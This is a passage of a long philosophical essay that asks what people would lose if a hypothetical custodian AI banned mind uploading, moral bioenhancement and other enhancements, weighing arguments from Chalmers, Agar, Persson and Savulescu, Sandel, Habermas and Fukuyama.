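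In the roadmap, emulations of insects are followed by those of mice, larger mammals and finally humans. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. At the present rate, human uploading is therefore a long way off, but the ban would also bind people thousands of years from now, when researchers would otherwise have had all that time to work on it.

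### Would the emulation be conscious?

Andregg says Eon's fly is conscious in a limited way, while Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious at all. No instrument can settle the matter for a fly or a human. Functionalists think a system's consciousness depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Biological theorists think only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, an emulation would feel nothing, even if it talked about its childhood and begged you not to switch it off.

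In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) defends functionalism by imagining that surgeons replace a person's brain bit by bit. Each artificial part responds to every signal exactly as the old part did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before and the person behaves no differently. By the end, none of the original brain is left. Three things could have happened to the person's consciousness during the replacement.

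If consciousness vanished suddenly when the surgeons replaced one part, they could have replaced that part in smaller and smaller pieces, until the person's whole consciousness depended on a single neuron or less. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely. If it faded gradually, then at some point the person saw only in black and white, for example, while sincerely describing a red sunset. They would have been thinking clearly but badly wrong about their own experience, which he also finds implausible. He concludes that consciousness most likely stayed the whole time, and so a complete emulation would be conscious too.

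Chalmers argues that consciousness, like computation, depends only on how a system is organised. Critics often object that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. He agrees, but points out that a simulated computer really does compute. He adds that nobody knows how neurons could produce consciousness either, so not knowing how silicon could do it is no reason to prefer neurons.

The philosopher John Searle reached the opposite conclusion with a different thought experiment. He imagined himself in a room, using a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to the ones that came in. People outside would think they were talking to a Chinese speaker, but Searle would not understand a word. He thought computers don't understand either, because they too only manipulate symbols by following rules.

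Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, uses Searle's view to describe what gradually replacing a brain with artificial parts might be like. He compares it to Alzheimer's disease, where a patient notices that her mind is going because she can no longer do things that used to be easy. Someone with artificial parts would go on doing everything as well as before, so she might lose her mind without finding out. Asking her how she felt wouldn't reveal the loss, since she would say she was fine either way.

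Chalmers doesn't rely on her answer, but he does assume that someone who thinks clearly could not be so wrong about her own experience. People can be very wrong about it, as when some who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see. But these people bump into furniture and invent excuses, so their thinking is impaired too, while the person in Chalmers's example reasons perfectly. Such cases therefore don't refute his argument, though it rests on a judgement about what is believable.

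Chalmers's thought experiment assumes perfect replacement parts, but a real scan might miss something that matters. Someone could also accept that artificial neurons in a skull would be conscious but doubt that a program would be. A computer may have far fewer processors than a brain has neurons, so each processor would have to simulate many neurons in turn, while the brain's neurons all work at once. Chalmers thinks it makes no difference whether the replacement parts sit in the head or run on a computer that communicates with the brain, as long as they do the same job.

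Others doubt that a mind could exist without a living body. In *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, David Lawrence replies that the body is only a conduit for experience, so a different body might change what an experience is like but wouldn't prevent it. If he is right, an upload would need some kind of body, but a simulated one might be enough.

### Would it be you?

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. Suppose you have a twin who is identical to you down to the last molecule and has the same thoughts and feelings. If somebody kills you, you don't survive just because your twin does. Chalmers uses this example to show that copying the organisation of a brain is not enough to preserve the person.

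On the psychological view, you survive if someone in the future has your memories, character and intentions, and has them because you did. On the bodily view, you survive only if your brain or your living body does. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is being connected to a future person in the right psychological way, whether or not that person is strictly you. The table applies each view to three kinds of uploading, assuming that the uploads are conscious.

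| View | A scan destroys your brain | Machines replace your neurons gradually | A scan leaves you alive beside a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | You survive | You survive | You and the copy have equally good claims |
| Bodily | You die | You probably die, though no single step kills you | You are the one with the old body |
| Parfit's | You keep what matters | You keep what matters | What matters continues in both |

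The last column is awkward for the psychological view. In Chalmers's example, Dave is scanned, BioDave walks out of the clinic and DigiDave runs on a computer. Both remember Dave's life equally well. But they can't both be Dave, because then they would be the same person, even though one might be happy while the other was in pain. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and his friends. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

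One answer is that you are whoever continues you most closely. Dave is then BioDave, who has the original body, if BioDave still exists, and otherwise DigiDave, the upload. But that makes Dave's survival as DigiDave depend on what happens to somebody else. He would wake up in the computer if a nurse remembered to destroy his old body, and in the hospital if she forgot. Chalmers thinks Parfit's approach gives optimists about uploading a better answer. On this view, Dave splits in two, much as a person might if surgeons put the halves of his brain into different bodies, and both resulting people give him what matters in survival.

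Gradual replacement is awkward for the bodily view. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that losing any one per cent could kill him. If they replaced one neuron at a time, the loss of a single neuron would have to kill him, yet people lose neurons all the time without dying. A defender of the bodily view could say that Dave dies by degrees, but the matter in everybody's brain also changes over the years, and few people think that is slowly killing them.

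If Dave can survive gradual replacement over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it in an hour or a minute. Chalmers sees no obvious point at which going faster becomes fatal, so perhaps even an instant scan would preserve Dave. A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages matter, because a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time remains the same ship, while a copy built next to it is a new one. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that for people the two methods preserve identity equally well.

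The philosopher Susan Schneider, among others, thinks a scan could at best produce a copy. Ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space. When a scanner sends data to a computer in another building, no part of the brain travels with it, and the scanner could send the same data to ten computers at once. This objection is strong if people are objects like chairs and planets, but much weaker if a person is more like a novel, which can exist in many copies and survive the burning of the manuscript.

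Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks that a person is both a particular individual and a type that can have more than one instance. He accepts that uploading would destroy the individual but says that it would preserve the type, just as a novel survives the burning of one copy if others remain. He argues that preserving the type may be worthwhile even for the individual who is destroyed. That argument might appeal more to a composer who wants a symphony finished than to someone who just wants to be alive next summer.

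Professional philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Some 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive, and 31% that you would die. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67% favoured survival and 22% favoured death. Among those who held a biological view, 12% favoured survival and 70% favoured death. The duplicate has an ordinary living brain, so someone could expect to survive the machine but not an upload.

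Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one. He is fairly confident that he would survive gradual replacement, and would happily choose it over an ageing body. His mixed attitude seems about right. The argument from gradual replacement makes it hard to insist that your neurons are essential to you, but the case of two copies is a reason not to be confident that a scan would save you.

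### Agar's wager

Agar thinks you can decide whether to upload without settling whether computers can be conscious. If they can, uploading will let you live longer and become far more intelligent. If Searle is right that they can't, uploading will kill you and leave a machine that feels nothing in your place. If you refuse, you stay alive in either case and can still have any enhancement that leaves your brain intact. He argues that even someone who is 80% sure that Searle is wrong should therefore refuse.

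A short calculation shows what this requires. Let *S* be the value of the life you would have if you stayed biological, *U* the value of your life as a successful upload, and *q* the chance that uploading kills you. If death is worth zero, uploading is the better bet when

(1 − *q*) × *U* > *S*

With *q* at 20%, *U* needs to be only 25% higher than *S*. Agar therefore has to show that an uploaded life would be less than 25% better, even though it might be thousands of times longer and lived by a far more intelligent mind.

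He gives two reasons. First, he thinks the early gains from enhancement would give people most of what they want, as the first million dollars does. That is why most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million. People with biological brains could live for centuries, stay healthy and learn languages with ease, and they have few desires that only an upload could satisfy. Second, he worries that people would lose their attachments. A parent would be as appalled to learn that she would soon stop caring about her children as to learn that she would soon be unable to protect them.

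Levy (2011) replies in *Searle's Wager* that Agar's principle would rule out far too much. If any chance of death made an action irrational, it would be irrational to drive to work, and IEET points out that almost everything people do carries some risk. This answers the claim that any risk is too high, but Agar's paper also says that a tiny risk might be worth taking. Levy's other objection, that the chance of dying is probably lower than Agar thinks, is more important, because many people would accept a 1% risk but very few healthy people would accept a 20% risk.

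Agar makes an exception for people who are already dying. Uploading might be a rational choice for someone with terminal cancer, because they have little to lose. He expects few such cases, because he thinks medicine will probably defeat ageing before anyone can upload a human. But the ban also stops people from curing ageing, so everyone would eventually have as little to lose as the cancer patient.

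Suppose a custodian AI lifted only the ban on uploading, and an upload would last 1,400 years, as long as the average person might live without ageing. An 80-year-old with about eight years left would gain years on average by uploading if her chance of surviving it were above 0.6%. She could instead ask technicians to preserve and scan her brain as soon as she died, which would risk almost none of those eight years, although Chalmers warns that dying might destroy much of the information that an upload needs.

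### What the ban costs in each case

If uploads are conscious, how much would be lost by barring uploading depends on whether uploads are the same people as the originals, and on whether preventing new people from existing counts as a loss.

| | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| The upload is you | The ban costs nearly all the life-years the future could contain | The ban costs people alive today the extra life they would have had as uploads |
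| The upload replaces you | The cost is almost the same, because new people's lives count in full | The ban costs people alive today little or nothing, and saves anyone who would have uploaded by mistake |

On the total view, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, it hardly matters whether you survive uploading. A happy upload who believes she is you adds the same well-being whether or not she is right. Most uploads would never have had a biological life, since people could create new minds or copy existing ones, so they would have no scan to survive.

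On the person-affecting view, it matters a great deal whether an uploaded person survives. If uploading only replaces people, someone who destroys her brain to become immortal is killing herself. Even then, existing people might lose something under the ban, because a dying father might want a copy of himself to bring up his daughter, and she might want that too. If Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters, the bottom row of the table is misleading, because people could get everything they reasonably want from survival without strictly surviving.

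If uploads are not conscious, the ban prevents a disaster on either view. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, hardly anyone will doubt that they are conscious, and the belief that replacement kills people will seem faintly ridiculous. He thinks this change of mind would be reasonable. But people would change their minds in the same way if the biological theorists were right and uploads were not conscious. Everyone might then upload, leaving billions of machines that behave like people but feel nothing.

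This is the best argument for barring uploading, though less drastic rules could prevent the same disaster. A custodian could forbid destroying a working brain but still let people copy themselves or scan the brains of the dead. It could also keep a large population biological. Those rules would protect people even if uploads feel nothing, without giving up all the lives that uploads would have if they do feel something. They would not prevent cruelty to conscious copies, which a custodian would have to police separately.

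### A town of a thousand people

Suppose a town has 1,000 old people who each have ten years left. They could have their brains scanned and destroyed now, and each emulation would run for 10,000 years. The town's computers also have room for 99,000 new emulated people, who would live equally long. Suppose there is a 50% chance that emulations are conscious and, if they are, a 40% chance that the originals survive as uploads. Each person who uploads then has a 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, chance of surviving.

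This table shows how many years of conscious life the town would lose under the ban. A minus sign means the ban saves years.

| What is true of uploads | Chance | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are conscious, and people survive as uploads | 20% | about 1 billion | about 10 million |
| They are conscious, but people don't survive | 30% | about 1 billion | −10,000 |
| They are not conscious | 50% | −10,000 | −10,000 |
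| Average, weighted by chance | | about 500 million | about 2 million |

On both views, the ban would lose many years of life on average, even though uploading has an 80% chance of killing everyone in the town. The townspeople have so few years left that they risk little for the chance of a very long life. On the total view, only the chance that the uploads are conscious affects the answer, so even with no chance of survival, the ban would still lose about 500 million years on average. On the person-affecting view, the ban would save 10,000 years in that case.

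Now suppose that people can cure ageing, and each of the townspeople has 1,400 years left instead of ten. Uploading still gives them more years on average, 2,000 each, but they now have far more to lose. If extra years matter less to someone who already has many, they should probably refuse. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length to the power 0.74. On that assumption, uploading is worth 0.2 × 10,000^0.74, or about 182, and staying biological is worth 1,400^0.74, or about 213. They should upload only if their chance of surviving is above about 23%. Agar's advice is therefore sensible for people who have stopped ageing, at least while they are this unsure of surviving.

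People who didn't age wouldn't have to stay unsure whether they would survive uploading, because they could wait several centuries for better scans and for the results of replacing volunteers' brains one per cent at a time. Experiments may never prove that an upload is conscious, but researchers could at least check that it remembered everything the original knew. A custodian that let people cure ageing could therefore bar uploading for a few hundred years with little loss to anyone alive today. If it permanently barred both the cure and uploading, people would lose their best chance of living much longer and their fallback if that failed.

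## What is lost if people can never be made morally better by biological means?

Moral bioenhancement aims to give people better motives and would mainly benefit those around them, whereas a longer life or a better memory mainly benefits the person who has it. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu first argued in 2008 that humanity may not survive without moral bioenhancement, and they developed the argument in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). A custodian AI that reliably prevented catastrophes would remove their main reason for urgency, but people would still treat one another badly in ways the AI allowed.

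### Old instincts and new weapons

For most of history, people lived in groups small enough that everyone knew each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, suggest that human moral psychology is still adapted to that life. But nuclear weapons have given a few states the power to destroy the world, and perhaps millions of people will acquire similar power this century through biological weapons, AI and other technologies.

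Persson and Savulescu add that harming people is much easier than helping them. On any day, a driver could kill several people by ploughing into a crowd, but she may never have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, because removing one card brings it down, while keeping it up requires nearly all of them. The worst harm, which they call Ultimate Harm, is making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do an equally great good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. They think moral education is probably not enough to prevent Ultimate Harm, so they argue that scientists should urgently look for biological methods as well.

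The philosopher John Harris objected that incompetent people are dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu agreed, and said they had claimed only that better motives are necessary, not sufficient. Those motives might have to be much better. Suppose a million people could each destroy civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The chance that someone tries is then about 63% a year. If moral bioenhancement made everyone ten times less likely to try, the chance would fall to about 10% a year, and somebody would still almost certainly try within fifty years.

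A custodian that stops every attempt doesn't need people to have better motives, and it protects them from careless scientists as well as wicked ones, so moral bioenhancement would make them no safer. In the open future, it might make people much safer. If better motives cut the risk of extinction each century to a tenth, humanity would last about ten times as long on average. That is a good reason to develop moral bioenhancement before anyone gives an AI control of the world, and success might make a custodian less necessary.

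### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu have themselves imagined a machine that prevents grave wrongs. The God Machine, in Savulescu and Persson (2012), *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, is a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Its inventors think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

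Harris called the God Machine horrific. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answered him with an example adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose you consider the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Without your knowledge, a mechanism in your brain would have forced that decision on you if you had been about to make the wrong one. Since the mechanism never acted, you decided for the same reasons as anybody else and deserve the same praise. Similarly, someone who stays in a room because she wants to, not knowing that the door is locked, stays freely. On this argument, the God Machine would leave most people as free as before, because they never come close to committing murder.

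Persson and Savulescu accepted that the machine would take some freedom from the people it stopped. They compared it to the law, but admitted that it goes further, because people can break a law. Harris thought that living under it would be like selling yourself into slavery, and that nobody could learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu replied that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, such as tax evasion, and that learning from the worst ones harms the victims too much. They quoted Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if a child has to suffer for it. They also suggested that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents, as long as the assembly could never permit the killing or torture of innocent people.

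Sparrow argued in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that even people the God Machine never interferes with would be unfree, because they would live at its mercy. This objection applies to any custodian that rules people, whatever it allows them to do to their own minds.

### Stopping the deed or changing the mind

A custodian AI could prevent murders without altering anyone's thoughts. Suppose a man wants to poison his brother. The God Machine would make him lose interest before he had finished deciding, without his knowing that anything had happened. A custodian that blocks only the act would let him decide and pour the poison, then take the glass away.

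The brother is equally safe in both cases, although in the second he may have to live with knowing what the man tried to do. The man has more freedom under the custodian, because he can choose evil even if he can't carry it out. He also knows what he chose, and might be so horrified that he changes, which is the kind of moral learning Harris wanted to protect. Or he might go on hating his brother and find a way to hurt him that the custodian allows, such as turning their mother against him.

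Neither the God Machine nor the custodian has made him a better person. Sparrow points out that sedative gas can stop an assault, but hardly anyone would call that moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu agree that a mechanism that only prevents wrong decisions is not moral enhancement, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motive to do right.

### Cruelty that a custodian would allow

Such a custodian would not stop a father from humiliating his daughter at dinner every night for fifteen years. It also would not stop people from neglecting their parents or dropping a friend who became ill. It could step in more often, but it would then have to supervise every conversation, and the loss of freedom might soon be worse than the unkindness.

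The father might want to change. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defended the use of biomedical technology by people like the father. He defined moral enhancement as changing oneself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give one better motives, taken together, than one would otherwise have had. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, so Douglas looked for emotions that, according to almost any moral theory, some people should feel less, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Both are usually bad motives, and both can interfere with good ones by biasing judgement or reducing sympathy. He allowed that a violent impulse is sometimes useful, for example when a stranger is being attacked in the street.

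If the father took a pill that weakened his temper, his family would benefit and nobody would lose, whereas greater intelligence may help one person get a job at another's expense. Douglas considered one way better motives could do harm. Two fishermen agree to limit their catches, and one of them is entirely selfish and knows what his partner will do. If his partner will overfish, the selfish man gets a payoff of 5 by keeping the agreement and 1 by breaking it. If his partner will keep the agreement, he gets 10 by keeping it and 11 by breaking it, so his partner's honesty tempts him to cheat. But with slightly different payoffs, an honest partner makes a selfish one behave better, so Douglas thought moral enhancement was unlikely to increase cheating overall.

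The ban might not cover every such pill. A custodian that treats illness could treat violent outbursts caused by a brain tumour, and perhaps the lack of sympathy found in psychopaths. It might also allow changes within the normal human range. Persson and Savulescu once suggested making men in general as sympathetic as women in general, which would not give anyone more sympathy than many people already have. A strict custodian would forbid even that, so people with ordinary faults could get no biological help with them.

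Some of the people who most need such help would refuse it. A father who is ashamed of how he treats his children might take the pill, but one who enjoys bullying them probably wouldn't. If the people willing to take it caused half of all everyday cruelty, and the pill halved their share, the total would fall by only a quarter.

### The freedom to fall

Harris took from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that people should be free to fall, meaning free to do wrong. He thought human freedom lay in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and feared that moral bioenhancement would close that gap. Persson and Savulescu replied that moral bioenhancement would not reduce freedom on either of the main views about free will. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, then someone who more often does what they think right because of a drug is as free as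 a naturally virtuous person. If free actions can't be fully determined, then no drug can fully determine what a free person does.

Sparrow thinks this answer overlooks that freedom also depends on who makes the change. A teacher who tries to improve a pupil's character has to offer reasons, and the pupil can argue back, whereas someone who drugs the pupil treats him as an object. But Sparrow accepts that people can change their own motives without losing their autonomy, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

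Douglas doubts that people who choose the change lose any freedom. A drug that weakened the father's temper would remove something that stops him from acting as he wants to on reflection, so it might make him freer. Even if he lost some freedom to be cruel, critics would still have to explain why that freedom matters more than his behaving well, a difficulty Pugh (2017) raises in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*. Philosophers disagree about which matters more. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes DeGrazia's view that moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is, while Bronstein asks whether moral perfection is worth a large loss of autonomy.

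A custodian that prevents catastrophes also weakens the case against moral bioenhancement. To protect the world from a few murderous people, governments would have to give a drug to nearly everyone, including those who refused it, and Harris's and Sparrow's objections to that are strong. If an AI is already protecting the world, nobody has to take the drug. Only people who wanted to be kinder or calmer would take it, and a ban would reduce their freedom rather than protect it.

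### Good character and good judgement

Imagine two villages where a custodian prevents all violence. People in the first are fond of their neighbours, while people in the second would rob and beat theirs if they could. If well-being is all that matters, the first village is better only because kind people are more pleasant to live with. Many people would think the first village better even if everyone in both were equally happy, because they value good character in itself. If they are right, a custodian can't make up for bad character by preventing its consequences.

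It is less clear that a drug could improve someone's character. According to Sparrow, many moral theories require a good person to act for the right reasons, and a drug that makes someone feel love or courage doesn't ensure that they love what deserves it or are brave in a just cause. Beer can make people brave, and ecstasy can make them feel compassionate, but neither makes them morally better. Persson and Savulescu answer that they want people to feel more sympathy when there is a reason for it, such as someone else's suffering. A drug that made people less aware of suffering could not produce that sympathy.

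Persson and Savulescu also think that many people know what they should do but don't care enough to do it. Someone might sincerely believe that he ought to give money to the poor and spend it on himself instead. Harris said that such a person needs only to "stiffen the sinews". They replied that this just means having stronger motives, which moral bioenhancement is supposed to provide.

People feel sympathy most for suffering they can see, so they also need good judgment about what matters. Harris argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the only reliable ways to make people more moral, now or in the foreseeable future, are upbringing, education and forms of cognitive enhancement that improve thinking in general. People under the ban would keep the first two and lose the third. A custodian could tell them where their moral beliefs were mistaken, but they might not be able to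 see why, and some would not believe it.

Mistaken beliefs would do less damage under a custodian because people would control less, but they could still do great damage to anyone the custodian didn't protect. For example, if the custodian let people farm animals as they do now, and farmed animals matter more than most people think, the mistake could cause enormous suffering for as long as it lasted.

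### What drugs have done so far

No existing drug makes people generally more moral. One candidate is citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of the brain chemical serotonin. The early evidence for it, published in 2010, came from people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas about harming an innocent person. Harris and his colleague Sarah Chan worried that a greater reluctance to cause harm could be a moral loss. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a plane, would have acted if he had been more averse to hurting people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the other passengers held back out of fear, not because they thought it wrong to tackle the terrorist, so the dilemmas are poor evidence about cases like this.

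Crockett, Siegel and colleagues had found that most people are more reluctant to inflict pain on someone else than on themselves. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), they tested whether drugs could change this. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* summarises their finding that SSRIs such as citalopram made people more averse to causing harm, while levodopa, which increases dopamine, made them less altruistic.

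Even a reliable effect might not be a moral improvement. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant, which is different from caring about others. In another experiment, researchers lowered people's serotonin before they played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People with lowered serotonin refused more offers. The reviewers call this aggressive, but someone who gives up money to punish a greedy offer could also be standing up for fairness.

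Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social attachment, has been studied for longer. In 2005, a team that included the economist Ernst Fehr gave people oxytocin or a placebo through the nose before they played a trust game. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the game. One player, the investor, decides how much money to give to another. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Investors who had taken oxytocin gave more.

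Other researchers struggled to repeat this. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* cites a 2015 review that counted six failed replications. Fehr then joined Carolyn Declerck and others in a large new trial, published in 2020. Oxytocin had no effect on trust among players who had a little contact before the game. The team concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". They noticed a possible effect in generally distrustful people who had no contact with the other player, but only when they searched the data afterwards.

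In August 2026, the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reported a test of that possibility. The researchers recruited 359 men who had scored low on a questionnaire about trust, gave them oxytocin or a placebo, and had them play the game anonymously. Those who took oxytocin gave about 15% more, or about 17% more when the researchers added 219 distrustful men from an earlier study. The researchers had stated their hypothesis in advance this time, so the result is much better evidence than the 2020 hint. But they tested only men, and the findings are evidence against the idea that oxytocin makes everyone more trusting.

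For a distrustful man who would otherwise give £10, the effect is about £1.50. It would also make him easier to swindle. Oxytocin's effects on generosity are also complicated. In a study reported in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026), a dose increased donations among people who had been through more hardship as children. Brain stimulation seems unlikely to do better. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, it will probably change only some kinds of moral decision, rather than make people better in general.

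People would therefore lose very little if a custodian banned only today's methods. A permanent ban would also stop scientists from finding better ones. Douglas thought scientists might be able to weaken simple emotional drives within a century or so. He cited evidence from twin and adoption studies that genes influence aggression, and research linking aggression to a particular gene and to serotonin. He didn't expect anyone to understand the biology of a belief in Kant's ethics that soon.

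Racism may be harder to treat than a bad temper. Harris argued that racism, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs, so people who hold those beliefs need to learn that they are wrong. Douglas replied in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, arguing that a treatment could also reduce racial aversion directly.

### Can institutions do the same work?

Sparrow thinks changing institutions would do more to improve people's behaviour than any biomedical programme. He blames war, terrorism and climate change mostly on economic and political inequality, and notes that some societies have avoided many of these dangers for long periods without altering anyone's brain. He also doubts that people who can't handle the technology they already have would use moral bioenhancement well. A government that could reliably change people's motives might find it easier and more useful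 to make them obedient than to make them good.

The history of slavery supports him. Nearly every country abolished legal slavery within about two centuries of the first abolitions, too quickly for human genes to have changed much. People with the same kind of brain as their slave-owning ancestors came to find slavery disgusting. Campaigns, laws and economic changes may correct many of the moral mistakes people still make, and the ban would not prevent them. If culture can do nearly everything that biology could, people would lose little from a ban on moral bioenhancement, even over thousands of years.

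A generous custodian would also remove some common causes of cruelty. Parents who never worried about money or worked until they were exhausted would probably lose their tempers less. But some rich, rested and well-educated parents still treat their children badly, so better circumstances would not help everyone. Suppose good institutions could prevent 80% of everyday cruelty, and safe drugs could prevent half of the rest. Under the ban, 20% of today's everyday cruelty would then remain, instead of 10%. Nobody knows the true figures, and the loss would be smaller if teachers and therapists eventually learned to help the people whom better institutions had failed to change.

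## What goods do bioconservatives think an unenhanced humanity keeps?

People under the ban would miss out on longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps kinder characters. Bioconservatives think they would also keep some valuable things that people in the open future might lose. If so, the ban does less damage than transhumanists claim, and it might even do good. But most of these writers were arguing about what parents, doctors and governments should do, and they might not want an AI to enforce their conclusions. Few of their arguments cover everything the ban forbids.

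### Talents as gifts

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case against Perfection*, argued that people who could engineer their own abilities would see those abilities as achievements and no longer as gifts. He thought this should matter to nonreligious people too. As a Commonweal review of his book explains, someone who calls an athlete gifted may mean only that her talent is beyond anyone's control.

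Sandel thought parents learn humility because they can't choose what their children are like. A father who hoped for a footballer gets a shy boy who collects beetles, and learns to love the son he has. People also escape blame for traits they didn't choose. Nobody criticises a basketball player for being too short, but his team-mates might if he could have chosen to be taller. And successful people have a reason to share with others as long as they see their success as partly luck. Sandel compared this to insurance, where healthy people help pay for the sick because nobody knows who will fall ill next, but would drop out if they knew they were safe.

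Enhanced people would not be self-made, though. A woman whose parents chose her genes did not earn her excellent memory, and she owes it to them and to the scientists who made the choice possible. Unenhanced people also forget about luck. Sandel himself complained in *The Tyranny of Merit*, which Theos (2020) describes as returning to some of the same arguments, that successful people already think they deserve what they have. Solidarity also depends on politics. Swedes pay much more tax than Americans to support people who fall ill or lose their jobs, and genes have little to do with that difference.

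Sandel's argument about blame is stronger. Under the ban, nobody could blame a mother for failing to give her daughter a better memory. But any new power to help people brings blame for not using it. Before the measles vaccine, nobody blamed parents whose child caught measles, and hardly anyone would give up the vaccine to be free of that responsibility.

The ban therefore has at most a modest benefit. That benefit would be smaller still under a custodian that feeds and cures everyone, because the poor and the sick would no longer depend on the generosity of the successful. Sandel's argument is strongest against choosing children's traits and applies less clearly to adults who enhance themselves. It hardly applies to curing ageing, since someone who is still healthy at ninety has no new talent to be proud of, especially if everyone else is healthy too.

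### Children whom nobody designed

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people can treat one another as equals partly because nobody has designed anybody else. In his view, parents who edit an embryo so that their daughter will be musical make a one-sided decision about her that she can never reverse and could never have made about them. If they had merely pushed her to practise, she could argue with them at fifteen and give up the violin. Habermas thought a designed child might not feel that she was the author of her own life. He accepted genetic treatment for serious diseases, because doctors can assume that almost anyone would consent to it.

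One reply to this argument is that dignity depends on "what we are and what we have the potential to become", not on pedigree or causal origin, as Bostrom wrote in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005, quoted in First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*). A girl who can think, love and quarrel with her parents is their equal, whoever chose her genes. An undesigned girl didn't choose her genes either. Upbringing can be just as hard to reverse as genes, since nobody chooses their first language and few people ever learn another as well.

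Habermas could answer that nobody planned an undesigned child's genes, so she has no plan to live up to. That difference matters if her parents want a violinist, but much less if they give her a better memory or a stronger immune system, which would help her with almost anything she decided to do. The ban would protect some children from ambitious parents but deprive many others of abilities they would have been glad to have. A law that let parents choose only generally useful traits would avoid much of that loss.

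Habermas's argument covers gene editing and, to a lesser extent, choosing among embryos. It does not apply to an adult who stops her own ageing, because she is deciding about herself. But it may apply to many of the digital minds that people could create in the open future. A businessman might design a thousand emulated workers who wanted only to do his accounts. They would be far more thoroughly designed than any edited child and would have much stronger grounds for complaint. On the total view, the number of digital minds that would live like that matters a great deal.

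### Equal rights and a shared nature

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on something all humans share. He called it Factor X, meaning whatever still entitles a person to respect when you ignore their skin colour, class, wealth and talents. He thought it consisted of reason, language, feeling and other human abilities working together, rather than any one of them alone. People who changed themselves enough might no longer share Factor X with everyone else. Fukuyama asked what rights they would then claim, and what would happen to the people they left behind.

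One reply is that people have equal rights because they all have enough of certain capacities, such as the ability to reason about what to do. Having more than enough doesn't give anyone extra rights. A professor of politics gets one vote, and so does an eighteen-year-old who knows nothing about politics. On this view, posthumans and ordinary humans would have the same rights, however much their abilities differed. But most humans think chimpanzees fall below the threshold, and posthumans might set a higher one that humans don't meet.

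Even if it would be wrong for posthumans to mistreat ordinary humans, ordinary humans might be unable to stop them. Bostrom distinguished this danger from the fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading. The bioethicist George Annas and two co-authors had warned in 2002 that posthumans might see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. Bostrom replied that people already differ greatly in strength and intelligence, and that laws stop the strong from killing the weak. Slave owners also shared a human nature with the people they enslaved, so a common biology does not reliably protect people from such treatment.

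Even so, Fukuyama's fear is reasonable. The strongest human can't fight off ten others, and the cleverest can't outwit a whole police force, but an enhanced group might be able to do both. If that were a serious risk without the ban, avoiding it could be the ban's greatest benefit. But an AI strong enough to enforce the ban could also protect ordinary humans from enhanced ones without forbidding enhancement.

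The danger of inequality comes mainly from greatly increased intelligence and from uploads that can copy themselves. A cure for ageing would create little inequality if everyone could have it, although Fukuyama, like Kass, had other worries about societies full of very old people.

### Is human nature worth keeping for its own sake?

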